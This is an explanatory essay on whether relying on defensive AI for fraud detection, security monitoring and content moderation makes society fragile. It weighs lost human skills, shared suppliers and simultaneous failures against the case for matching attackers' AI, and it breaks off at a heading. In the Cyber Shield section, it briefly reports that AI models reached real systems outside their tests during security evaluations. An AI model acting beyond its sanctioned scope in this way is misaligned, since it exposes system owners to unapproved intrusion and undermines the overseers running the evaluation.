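# Societal dependence on defensive AI systems as a source of fragility

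## What defensive AI does and what it means to depend on it

Defensive AI means machine-learning systems that people use to detect, block or repair harm. These systems derive their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. They range from simple classifiers, which sort items into categories, to agents built on large language models, which can carry out a chain of steps unaided. Banks use them to spot fraudulent payments, companies and governments use them to find intruders in their networks, and social media platforms use them to filter out harmful posts. They stop a great deal of harm, but an institution that relies on one for its defence may be unable to cope when it breaks. If many institutions are this dependent, society as a whole is vulnerable.

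Much of the policy interest in defensive AI comes from the idea of societal adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines this as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The paper distinguishes adaptation from capability-modifying measures, which limit what capabilities exist or who has them, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by releasing it in stages. Climate policy similarly distinguishes mitigation, which cuts emissions, from adaptation, which prepares for the warming that happens anyway. Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation because limits on capabilities get harder to enforce as costs fall. By one estimate, the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth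 of that.

Bernardi and colleagues' running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are messages tailored to trick a particular employee. The target company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, which they call avoidance; install tools that warn staff of suspicious emails, which is defence; or plant false documents on its servers so that a successful thief gains less, which is remedy. Defensive AI mostly falls under defence, and they recommend that governments encourage it. But they also list growing reliance on AI decision-makers among the risks to which society has to adapt. A defensive system can therefore help society adapt to one risk while adding to another. How much it adds depends on what the system does and on who could do the job without it.

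### How three defensive systems work

When a customer pays by card, the shop's request goes to the bank that issued the card, which has to answer almost at once. Software at the bank gathers facts about the payment: the amount, the type of shop, the country, the device, the time since the last purchase, and how much the payment departs from the customer's habits. A model trained on past payments, each labelled as legitimate or fraudulent, uses these facts to produce a score that estimates how likely the payment is to be fraud. The bank compares the score with thresholds chosen by its staff. It approves payments with low scores and blocks those with very high ones. For scores in between, it may ask the customer for more proof, such as a code sent to a phone, or hold the payment until a fraud analyst has reviewed it. Staff therefore review some of the uncertain payments, and they become involved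 again later if a customer disputes a charge or complains about a refusal. Those disputes supply labels for the next round of training.

Fraud is harder to detect in bank transfers, because the criminal may have fooled the customer. According to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), losses on credit transfers in the European Economic Area (EEA) came to €2.2 billion in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of those losses, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the payments themselves. In such cases the password and code are genuine, so the bank can detect the fraud only from an unusual payment pattern.

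Any threshold produces both false positives, which are harmless items wrongly blocked, and false negatives, which are harmful items wrongly let through. In the first half of 2023, about 0.015% of card payments by number were fraudulent, as The Paypers reported from European supervisors' data, so a million payments would contain about 150 frauds. (The share varies by country, and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) puts it at around 0.01% there, or 100 in a million.) The table shows how a hypothetical model might handle those million payments at three thresholds, with error rates invented for illustration.

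| Threshold | Frauds blocked | Frauds missed (false negatives) | Honest payments blocked (false positives) | Share of blocked payments that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 60 | 200 | 31% |
| Middle | 120 | 30 | 1,000 | 11% |
| Low | 135 | 15 | 5,000 | 3% |

At the middle setting, the model passes 99.9% of honest payments, yet roughly nine in ten of the payments it blocks are honest. Fraud is so rare that even a tiny error rate on honest payments produces far more wrongful refusals than correct ones. Moving from the middle setting to the low one stops 15 more frauds but refuses 4,000 more honest payments, which is worthwhile only if a missed fraud costs more than about 270 wrongful refusals. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, whereas a better model would reduce both at every setting.

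The same arithmetic applies to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for intruders. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides the team's work into collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools. Servers, laptops and firewalls send their logs to a central system, which checks them against rules for known attacks. Other tools sit on individual machines and look for abnormal behaviour. Where these tools use machine learning, a model scores how far an activity departs from the baseline, and a score over the threshold raises an alert. An analyst then dismisses the alert or investigates it. For routine cases the centre may run an automated playbook,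 a fixed sequence of actions that can cut a laptop off from the network or revoke a user's access with little human input. Centres have recently begun using language models to summarise incidents and answer analysts' questions about the logs.

A person normally decides how to respond to an alert, and that person is short of time. Mohsin and colleagues cite estimates that up to 80%, or even 99%, of alerts are false positives. Both figures are upper limits, so the rate at a typical centre may be lower. They also cite a global study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. If an ignored alert was genuine, the intruder gets through even though the software detected the intrusion.

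When someone uploads a video to a platform, software splits it into images, sound and text, and classifiers score these against the platform's rules. Each type of violation, such as nudity or the sale of drugs, gets its own score. If a score is above a high threshold, the platform removes the video without anyone watching it. If the score is middling, the platform sends the video to a human moderator. Videos with lower scores go live, and a moderator may see them later if users report them. Uploaders can also appeal a removal, and a person may then review the case.

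Appeals give some idea of the false positives. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act, or about 50 million. The error rate for moderation in general is surely lower, since people tend to appeal when they think they have a case. TikTok reports a far lower error rate. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU were confirmed as correct in the second half of 2025. Neither number covers the harmful posts that classifiers let through, which are harder to count because somebody has to find them first.

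### How far each field relies on AI now

Most UK financial firms use AI in some form. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of them were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the regulators warn that the two samples differ. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents take actions such as initiating payments within the next year.

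These totals cover every purpose from coding to customer service. The figure for fraud alone is 58% of the financial firms surveyed worldwide for the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Computer Weekly reports a higher figure, 71%, from the banking-software supplier Finastra, but Finastra surveyed only executives at large firms and grouped fraud detection with risk management.

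Many of these firms also share suppliers. DIGIT reports that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that UK firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and that three providers accounted for 79% of the firms' cloud and computing relationships. Garvey and colleagues found that 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI. These figures make it plausible that the firms' fraud defences also share a supplier, but they do not establish it.

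Security teams have adopted AI quickly but often informally. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the training organisation SANS, found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Elsewhere, analysts mostly use the tools individually, often with no agreed way to check the output. Most teams buy their AI, with 38% using vendors' products unaltered and 31% customising existing tools, while 20% build their own. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) reports that, in a separate SANS survey, active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, while the share of practitioners reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects and responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63%.

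Content moderation has gone furthest in relying on automation. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically with no human review, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The company had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Worldwide, the automated share is a little lower. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 175 million videos removed in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of all uploads, of which automated tools caught 153 million.

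TikTok may be an extreme case. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions on eight very large platforms, found that the vast majority were automated, but that TikTok, YouTube and X had the most distinctive practices. Automation also doesn't have to involve AI. Platforms can match uploads against digital fingerprints of files they have already banned, which doesn't require a learned model.

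### Use and dependence

A service can use defensive AI without depending on it, so adoption figures don't measure dependence. A service depends on its defensive AI if its operators could not keep the service acceptably safe after losing the AI at short notice. The test is what would happen if someone switched the AI off tomorrow.

TikTok's moderators in Europe fairly clearly could not replace its automated systems, which removed some 98 million uploads in six months. To do the same by hand, each of the 3,738 moderators would have had to remove about 26,000 more uploads, or roughly 200 every working day. If such uploads make up 0.5% of the total in Europe, as they do worldwide, a moderator would need to look at some 40,000 uploads a day to find those 200. Fingerprint matching and user reports would catch some of them, but nowhere near all. Rehiring the moderators who left would not make up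 the difference.

A bank might get through a week without its fraud model on card payments, but with higher losses. Its staff could not replace the model, because checking a million payments at one minute each would take about ten people a full year. The bank would still have fixed spending limits and strong customer authentication, the EU rule that a payer must prove identity in at least two ways. The European Banking Authority reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require such checks, though cross-border payments may also be riskier for other reasons. The bank would be more exposed on transfers, because authentication does little against a scam in which the victim approves the payment.

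Security teams probably vary most in how much they depend on AI. If AI became unavailable, an analyst who occasionally asks a chatbot to explain a log entry would lose a convenience, which is why the 79% figure overstates dependence. A team that relies on AI to sort its alerts would have to sort them all by hand. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts that workload at more than 3,000 alerts a day and notes that two-thirds of teams already cannot keep up. Some teams may also depend on AI without counting it, since the detection products they buy often use machine learning.

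Dependence becomes dangerous when there is no working fallback, an arrangement that takes over when the usual one fails. A hospital depends on electricity, for example, but keeps a generator as its fallback. The danger can grow through lock-in, as each year of reliance makes going back more expensive. Dependence on defensive AI could do harm in three ways. First, staff who stop doing the work by hand may lose the skill to take it over again, and newcomers may never learn it. Second, many institutions may come to rely on one model or supplier, so that a single fault affects all of them. Third, defences that different firms built and run separately may still miss the same attack at the same time, leaving none to cover for the others.

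## The case that dependence makes society more fragile

The strongest argument that dependence makes society more fragile is that lost skills, shared suppliers and simultaneous failures make one another worse, though each might be manageable alone.

1. Defensive AI works. It stops more harm than the staff and procedures it replaces, so institutions cut back on both.
2. Each cut makes sense for the institution that makes it, because the old arrangement costs money and adds little while the AI is running.
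3. Institutions buy their AI from the same few suppliers.
4. Ordinary losses fall, but the worst possible loss grows, because one fault can now disable many defences at once.
5. Quiet years encourage further cuts. By the time a failure exposes the weakness, the people and procedures that could have taken over have gone.

The argument draws on several fields. Economists have mostly explained why firms let skills lapse, while writers on AI safety and financial regulation have concentrated on shared suppliers. Security researchers have touched on both.

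### Why each institution cuts the alternative

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Skilled staff catch some of the errors the checker misses. As the checker improves, fewer errors remain for them to catch, so each hour of training helps less and the organisation pays for fewer hours. In one numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and the organisation with the worst detects 86.8%. But the organisation with the best checker has stopped routine practice, and when the checkers first fail it detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the other. The gap narrows to six percentage points within ten periods because retraining starts at once.

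These numbers come from a model, so they don't measure how large the effect is in a real team. The model does show that skill can be lost without anyone being careless. Its managers foresee the loss and bear the full cost of the errors, but they still stop the practice because that is cheaper on average.

A more reliable AI can also make skills harder to keep up. *Three Ceilings*, a paper on markets for expert services, assumes that staff learn only when they review a case the AI got wrong, and that their skill fades with the cases they don't review. *Three Ceilings* (2026) derives the share of cases that people must review for their skill to hold steady:

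share = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is how often the AI fails, φ is how much staff learn from a failure they review, and γ is how fast skill fades through disuse. If, for illustration, γ is one hundredth of φ, people must review about 9% of all cases when the AI fails in 10% of them, half when it fails in 1%, and 91% when it fails in 0.1%. At that last failure rate, the AI saves hardly any labour. This result depends heavily on the assumption that staff learn only from real failures, so drills with simulated attacks would weaken it.

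*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists possible weaknesses of AI in cyber security, three of which bear on dependence. People may lose skills that they no longer use. Designers may leave out any means of human operation, as with a self-driving car that has no steering wheel or an industrial control system that has no console. And the same bias may appear everywhere, whereas many separate people would have made different mistakes. Lohn adds that people, though often the weak link in security, are hard for a hacker to control directly, so replacing them removes a form of resilience. He offers these weaknesses as prompts for brainstorming, alongside a list of AI's strengths, and does not say which will prove true.

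### Why one firm's good decision can harm the sector

A bank that trains fraud analysts does not keep the whole benefit, because the analysts can take their skills to another bank. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, study a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. Giving the workers more of the task lowers output today but preserves the skill the firm will need when the AI fails. If workers can leave and care little about what a job teaches them, the firm invests less in their skill than it would if they had to stay. If they care a lot about learning, it may invest more to attract them. A security team that competes for ambitious analysts may therefore have good reason to keep them in practice.

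The problem is probably worse for beginners. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares a profession's expertise to a shared pasture. An employer that replaces a junior post with AI keeps the entire saving, but the eventual shortage of experts affects every employer that hires from the same pool. An employer that keeps training juniors pays for it and then loses some of them to competitors. Cyber security seems to fit this description. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that if AI does all the basic vulnerability scanning, ticket sorting and log analysis, the industry loses the work that its senior experts trained on.

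Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, presents a preliminary economic model of knowledge work in general. In the model, society's ability to catch AI errors depends on people's total unaided skill. People who rely on AI consider the future value of their skill to themselves but not to others, so they adopt more AI than would be best for society. Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises as reliance grows.

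These arguments are all theoretical. Lovett presents the depletion of whole professions as a prediction that evidence could refute, and notes that communities have often managed shared resources well by agreeing on rules. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a different paper with almost the same title, examines a model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which AI erodes society's shared knowledge. The paper accepts that this side effect is credible but objects that the predicted collapse depends on how readily people stop making an effort, which nobody has measured. It also points to a long record of similar alarms about earlier technologies.

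### Why the same suppliers keep turning up

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by 96 experts, treats market concentration and single points of failure (components whose failure disrupts the whole system) as a systemic risk of general-purpose AI. It attributes concentration mainly to costs. Developing a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but answering one more query costs little, so the supplier with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. That supplier also collects the most user data, which it can use to improve its next model. If banks and government agencies relied on the same model, a security flaw in it could expose them all to attack at the same time.

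The report acknowledges that there is no established method for modelling how such a failure would spread, so the concern rests more on scenarios than on measurement. The concentration of suppliers is better documented. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to large language models by late 2025. However, much defensive AI does not use language models.

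Buying from a leading supplier usually makes sense, because the buyer gets a better product and someone to call when it breaks. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British financial regulation, argues that when many firms make the same reasonable choice, they become vulnerable together, since a fault in a widely used model affects all of them at once. Countries can be in a similar position. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), access to the most advanced AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and a country can lose that access.

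Lohn accepts that relying on one or a few AI defenders could expose many targets through a single weakness, but he gives two reasons to doubt that AI would make this risk worse. Cyber security already relies on shared code and a handful of large vendors, so AI would replace one concentrated market with another. An AI can also be told to vary its methods, which is harder to arrange among thousands of people who copy code from the same websites. Whether AI makes things worse therefore depends on how alike defences already were and on whether anyone tells the AI to vary them.

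### Smaller ordinary losses and a larger disaster

An invented example shows how a sector can become safer on average and more fragile at once. Twenty banks together lose 100 a year to fraud. They all adopt the same AI, and their combined losses in a normal year fall to 40. But each year there is a 1% chance that the shared system fails, which would cost them another 2,000. Their average yearly loss is now 60 (40 plus 1% of 2,000), but a year when the system fails costs them 2,040, about twenty times what they used to lose.

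Now suppose the banks had bought equally good systems that fail independently, each with a 1% chance a year of costing its owner 100.

| Arrangement | Loss in most years | Average loss | Loss in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate AI systems | 40 | 60 | 140, when one bank's system fails (about one year in six) |
| One shared AI system | 40 | 60 | 2,040 (one year in a hundred) |

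The last two arrangements look the same in an individual bank's accounts. Either way, the bank loses 2 in most years and faces a 1% chance of losing another 100. If a separate system cost slightly more, the bank would gain nothing by paying for it. It might even prefer to fail alongside its rivals, since its customers would have nowhere better to go. The difference is large for the public, because customers can move their money when one bank is stricken but not when twenty are stricken at once.

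On average, the shared AI is still better than no AI. Over a century, losses would total about 6,000 with it, including the disaster, and 10,000 without it. For the fragility argument to hold, either a single loss of 2,000 must do more damage than twenty losses of 100, for instance because it sets off a bank run or leaves nobody able to help, or the chance of failure must be higher than people think. At 3% a year, the AI saves nothing on average, and above 3% the banks would have been better off without it.

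### Why the warning comes late

It is hard to judge a risk of this size from experience. With a 1% chance of failure each year, the banks have a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If the true chance were 5%, they would lose 140 a year on average, more than they lost without AI, but they would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without a failure.

Meng describes how quiet periods can make matters worse. People in the model estimate the risk from how often they have seen a crisis, so every year without one lowers their estimate. If banks start with an estimate of a 3% chance of failure and lower it by a tenth each year, they will estimate only about 1% after ten quiet years, whatever the real risk is. They then rely on the AI more, which in the model raises the real risk. Near the point where the system becomes fragile, expected losses also grow faster than reliance does, because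 a failure becomes both more likely and more costly. Doubling both the chance and the cost of a failure, for example, would quadruple the average yearly loss. Meng acknowledges that people who understood how reliance creates risk would not necessarily be reassured by a quiet period. Regulators could perhaps recognise the risk in this way, if they had the data.

The loss of skills is also hard to notice. Lovett points out that overfishing shows up in smaller catches, whereas a profession that has stopped training beginners can look healthy for years because its existing experts still catch the AI's mistakes. Hiring figures for young workers would show the problem earlier, but employers may mistake a fall in junior hiring for a temporary adjustment.

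Retraining staff after an AI system fails comes too late to help with that failure. Gan and Gan give an example in which new training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose 10% of their skill in each period. To stay above the minimum, the organisation has to start with 37% more skill than it needs. For an organisation without that margin, the quickest remedy may be more AI. Meng calls this a false-correction loop, in which firms under pressure to keep up their output use more AI to fix the AI's failures and so become more dependent on it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends that governments instead pay for a reserve of human experts, who would keep up their skills by practising on simulated crises.

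### What the argument has to show

Each link in the chain is plausible, but the argument as a whole depends on three claims about the real world.

The argument depends on defenders' skills decaying enough to matter. Studies of doctors and airline pilots suggest that routine automation can weaken unaided performance, though the effect may differ for defenders. Decay also matters only as long as AI needs people to take over from it. Lovett acknowledges that the problem he describes would change if AI became fully reliable without oversight.

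The case for fragility depends on many defences failing at the same time. A common supplier can cause this, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. But the number of suppliers is not enough to establish how often defences fail together. Two banks that use the same model with different data, thresholds and staff may not fail on the same day, and two that use different models may still miss the same new kind of scam.

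A fallback is worth having only if it reduces the harm from a failure enough to justify its cost. Suppose the twenty banks keep a reserve of analysts and manual procedures that costs 10 a year and halves the cost of a shared failure. Their average loss stays at 60, but the loss in their worst year falls from 2,040 to 1,050, which looks like a bargain. If the reserve turns out to be too slow or too small to help, they pay 10 a year for nothing. TikTok has too few European moderators to replace its classifiers, however well they keep up their skills, so a fallback there would have to reduce the work, for example by limiting how much people can upload while the classifiers are down.

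## The case for adopting defensive AI as fast as attackers adopt AI

Supporters of rapid adoption accept that defensive AI can fail, but they think it is more dangerous for attackers to have AI while defenders go without. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments give AI companies incentives to build defensive systems and make them available. They reason that the best models tend to be ahead of the ones anyone can get, so defenders with early access could find and fix flaws before attackers have the tools to exploit them.

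Bernardi and colleagues cite Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and secure software. He also wants defences that don't concentrate power, so he would presumably object to relying on one company's AI to protect everyone.

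In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that adversaries were already using AI to move faster and added, "Defenders must do the same." Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that keeping pace with the most advanced AI will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for a decade.

### What AI has found and fixed so far

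The best-controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US military research agency DARPA finished in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams' systems searched the code without human help. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four-fifths, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152. Because the organisers had planted the flaws, they could count how many the systems missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that have survived years of review.

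AI has also found bugs that human reviewers missed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how Google's AI system Big Sleep found one in SQLite, a widely used database program, early enough for developers to fix it before release. In 2026 Mozilla reported 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found in the Firefox browser. Anthropic had at first restricted the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, a head start much like the one Bernardi and colleagues want.

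Readers can't tell from the total of 271 how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If that is right, defenders' head start matters a great deal, because the model would help attackers at least as much once they had it.

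The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* illustrates the risk of adopting defensive AI slowly. In a month-long pilot, teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan code that their departments had already published. They reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let outsiders run their own programs on government systems. In one case, an outsider could have done this by posting a specially worded comment on a code-sharing site. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

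The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff and visiting specialists' time. Some of the findings were already known and covered by other safeguards, and the case study includes no comparison with a team working without AI. People were still essential. One team ran each program through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and then had a person check every line of the result. The models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them.

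In the pilot, many of the leading and near-leading models scanned code about equally well when the process was well designed. A department that can replace one model with another depends less on a single supplier, provided that it has built its process to allow the switch.

The number of software fixes has grown quickly. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. Defenders may be ahead, though perhaps only until attackers catch up.

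Evidence on fraud is weaker, even though banks have used machine learning for longer. The US Treasury reported that it prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fraud and improper payments in the 2024 financial year, up from about $650 million the year before. It attributed only $1 billion of this to machine learning, which helped staff identify check fraud sooner, and that money was recovered after the fraud. Without a comparison group, the Treasury can't show how much it would have recovered anyway. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, said that its members stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, but that total covers every kind of security check. These figures are consistent with AI preventing a lot of fraud, but they do not measure how much.

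### Attacks that outpace people

When a software maker announces a flaw, it tells customers what to patch but also shows attackers where to look. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 estimate that a skilled person took about three weeks to turn a known flaw into a working attack. They expect AI to shorten this time and to let less skilled people do the work. The NCSC said in 2025 that the gap between the announcement of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. A firm that patches after two weeks would be in time if attacks took three weeks to arrive, but would be exposed for eleven days if they arrived after three. Only 32% of UK businesses have a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, according to a government survey that Murphy and Stone cite.

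Attackers may also need less time once they are inside a network. Murphy and Stone mention a demonstration in which the security company Palo Alto Networks used AI agents to steal data orders of magnitude faster than earlier attackers had. Palo Alto sells defences against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result. If real attacks are as fast, an analyst who opens the alert an hour later will be too late to stop the theft.

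A simple model shows why supporters care about keeping pace. Murphy and Stone summarise a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argue that extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not fixed, but a given program contains only so many flaws. Suppose it has 100, and each side's chance of finding one does not depend on whether the other has found it. Then:

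usable flaws = 100 × a × (1 − d)

Here a is the share of flaws that the attacker finds, and d is the share that the defender finds and fixes.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds and fixes | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 |

If attackers and defenders improve together, the number of open flaws rises before it falls. If only the attacker improves, the defender ends up with 81 open flaws instead of 9. The model understates the risk to defenders because one usable flaw may be enough for an attacker, and new code brings new flaws. But it overstates the risk when both sides use the same AI, since they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who runs it first can close the ones the attacker would have found.

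In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), published on his blog MalwareTech, security researcher Marcus Hutchins doubts that machine-speed attacks are new. He recounts that the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself in 2017 and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers without any AI. Hutchins limited the damage by activating the program's built-in off switch. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, so routine, prompt patching would have protected most victims.

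His objection is a good one against anyone who sells AI as the only answer to fast attacks, but it has less force against the claim that attacks will become more common. WannaCry relied on a leaked exploit that the US National Security Agency had known about for years, and few criminals can count on such a leak. AI could make new exploits easier to develop. Even so, the argument from speed is partly a forecast. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NCSC said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks carry out every stage of an intrusion on real systems.

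### The understaffed alternative

Many institutions never had skilled security staff whose abilities AI could erode, so the fragility argument's comparison between relying on AI and having skilled people does not fit them. In the survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of UK businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cyber security training in the past year. Larger organisations do have security teams, but many of these teams already leave most of their alerts unread.

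Staff and budgets do not guarantee security either. The credit agency Equifax had an executive responsible for security, a staffed IT department and regular audits. In March 2017 it learned of a serious flaw in software it used and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old web application. Two months later, attackers broke in through that application and copied records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Murphy and Stone point out that Equifax relied on employees to remember which software each application used, whereas an automated inventory does not depend on anyone's memory.

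But the Equifax case supports automation more than machine learning, because an automated inventory is not AI. Auditors had recommended one years earlier, along with automated patching, and the company had not acted on the advice. The case also suggests that an organisation can own good tools and still fail to use them.

The claim that an understaffed organisation has nothing to lose has another problem. A small business that buys defensive AI may feel safer and put more of its records and services online. If the AI then stops working, the business has as few staff as before but much more to protect. The argument is weakest for large banks and telephone companies, which do have expertise to lose and whose failure would hurt the most people.

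### Firms that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone use the term trailing-edge organisations for firms that run old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. Such firms have often avoided attack because attacks used to require scarce skilled labour. Suppose an attack costs a criminal $5,000 in labour and has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000. The expected return is $2,000, so the criminal looks for a better target. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same firm becomes worth attacking, although its defences have not changed.

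Murphy and Stone expect this for three reasons. AI can take over work that attackers now do by hand, it lets people with little technical knowledge launch attacks, and it may remove the habits and reused code that investigators use to identify culprits. They also note that firms rarely pay for the harm that breaches do to their customers. A firm may therefore spend too little on security even if it fully understands its own risk, which gives governments a reason to subsidise or require defence.

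It is less clear whether defensive AI will reach these firms. Murphy and Stone expect AI's improvements to defence to bring only limited relief, and they think many firms will invest only after an attack has done substantial damage. An organisation that takes months to install a free patch is unlikely to adopt an AI agent quickly, and is more likely to receive AI as part of a product it already buys. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects that in the short term many organisations will mainly use tools from the leading AI firms. The organisations with the most to gain from defensive AI may thus end up sharing a few suppliers, which is what worries people who make the fragility argument.

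### A shield for a whole country

Britain wants to provide some of this defence nationally. In July 2026 the NCSC published plans for Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, "red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended them, and the organisations that own the systems would control the agents.

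Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) lists what the NCSC thinks Cyber Shield needs. Its agents must be reliable enough to make significant changes in real time and able to explain them. They must cooperate securely across organisations, share what they learn about threats, and find and fix flaws without waiting for people. The system must also scan important British networks and take protective measures nationwide, such as blocking a malicious web domain. Some scanning is already automated, but fully autonomous repair does not exist, and the NCSC says parts of the plan need significant progress in research.

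The NCSC has set no timetable, but its parent agency, GCHQ, wants a working system within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. Michael Adjei, an engineering director at the security company Illumio, told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep most critical organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse added that attackers today breach most victims through weak passwords and misconfigured systems, not through sophisticated AI-driven attacks.

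Cyber Shield could also create the shared weakness that the fragility argument describes. Local control of the agents should help contain a fault, but if agents share warnings and can block things nationwide, a false alarm could spread as fast as a true one. Red agents could reach real systems outside their tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

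### Why defence is harder to automate

In the NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why defenders cannot simply copy attackers. He begins with the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

In Martin's summary, Chismon also argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malicious program contacts its owner. A defender's AI often has no such signal, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender works on live systems, where a patch might disconnect every remote worker or a new firewall rule might stop the company from taking orders. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each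 action and answer for it, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants defenders to match attackers' pace, but it affects some defensive work less than others. A system that searches code before release gets a clear signal, because it can show that an input crashes the program and that a repaired version handles it. It can also make mistakes without interrupting anyone's business. The successes in the DARPA contest and at Google were of this kind, so they are good evidence for using AI to find flaws and draft repairs, but much weaker evidence for letting AI defend a working network alone.

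Chismon proposes that organisations judge each use of AI by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An AI that summarises threat reports for an analyst scores well on all five, and he suggests starting with such uses. Fraud detection also does fairly well. A wrongly blocked card payment affects one customer, who can usually prove their identity and try again. Later disputes show the bank which decisions were wrong. Blocking a domain nationwide would have enormous reach, and reversing it might not undo the harm.

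The framework works best for one decision at a time. A shared model can make the same mistake everywhere at once, so organisations that follow Chismon's advice would also need to know who else uses the same system.

### What supporters concede about fallbacks

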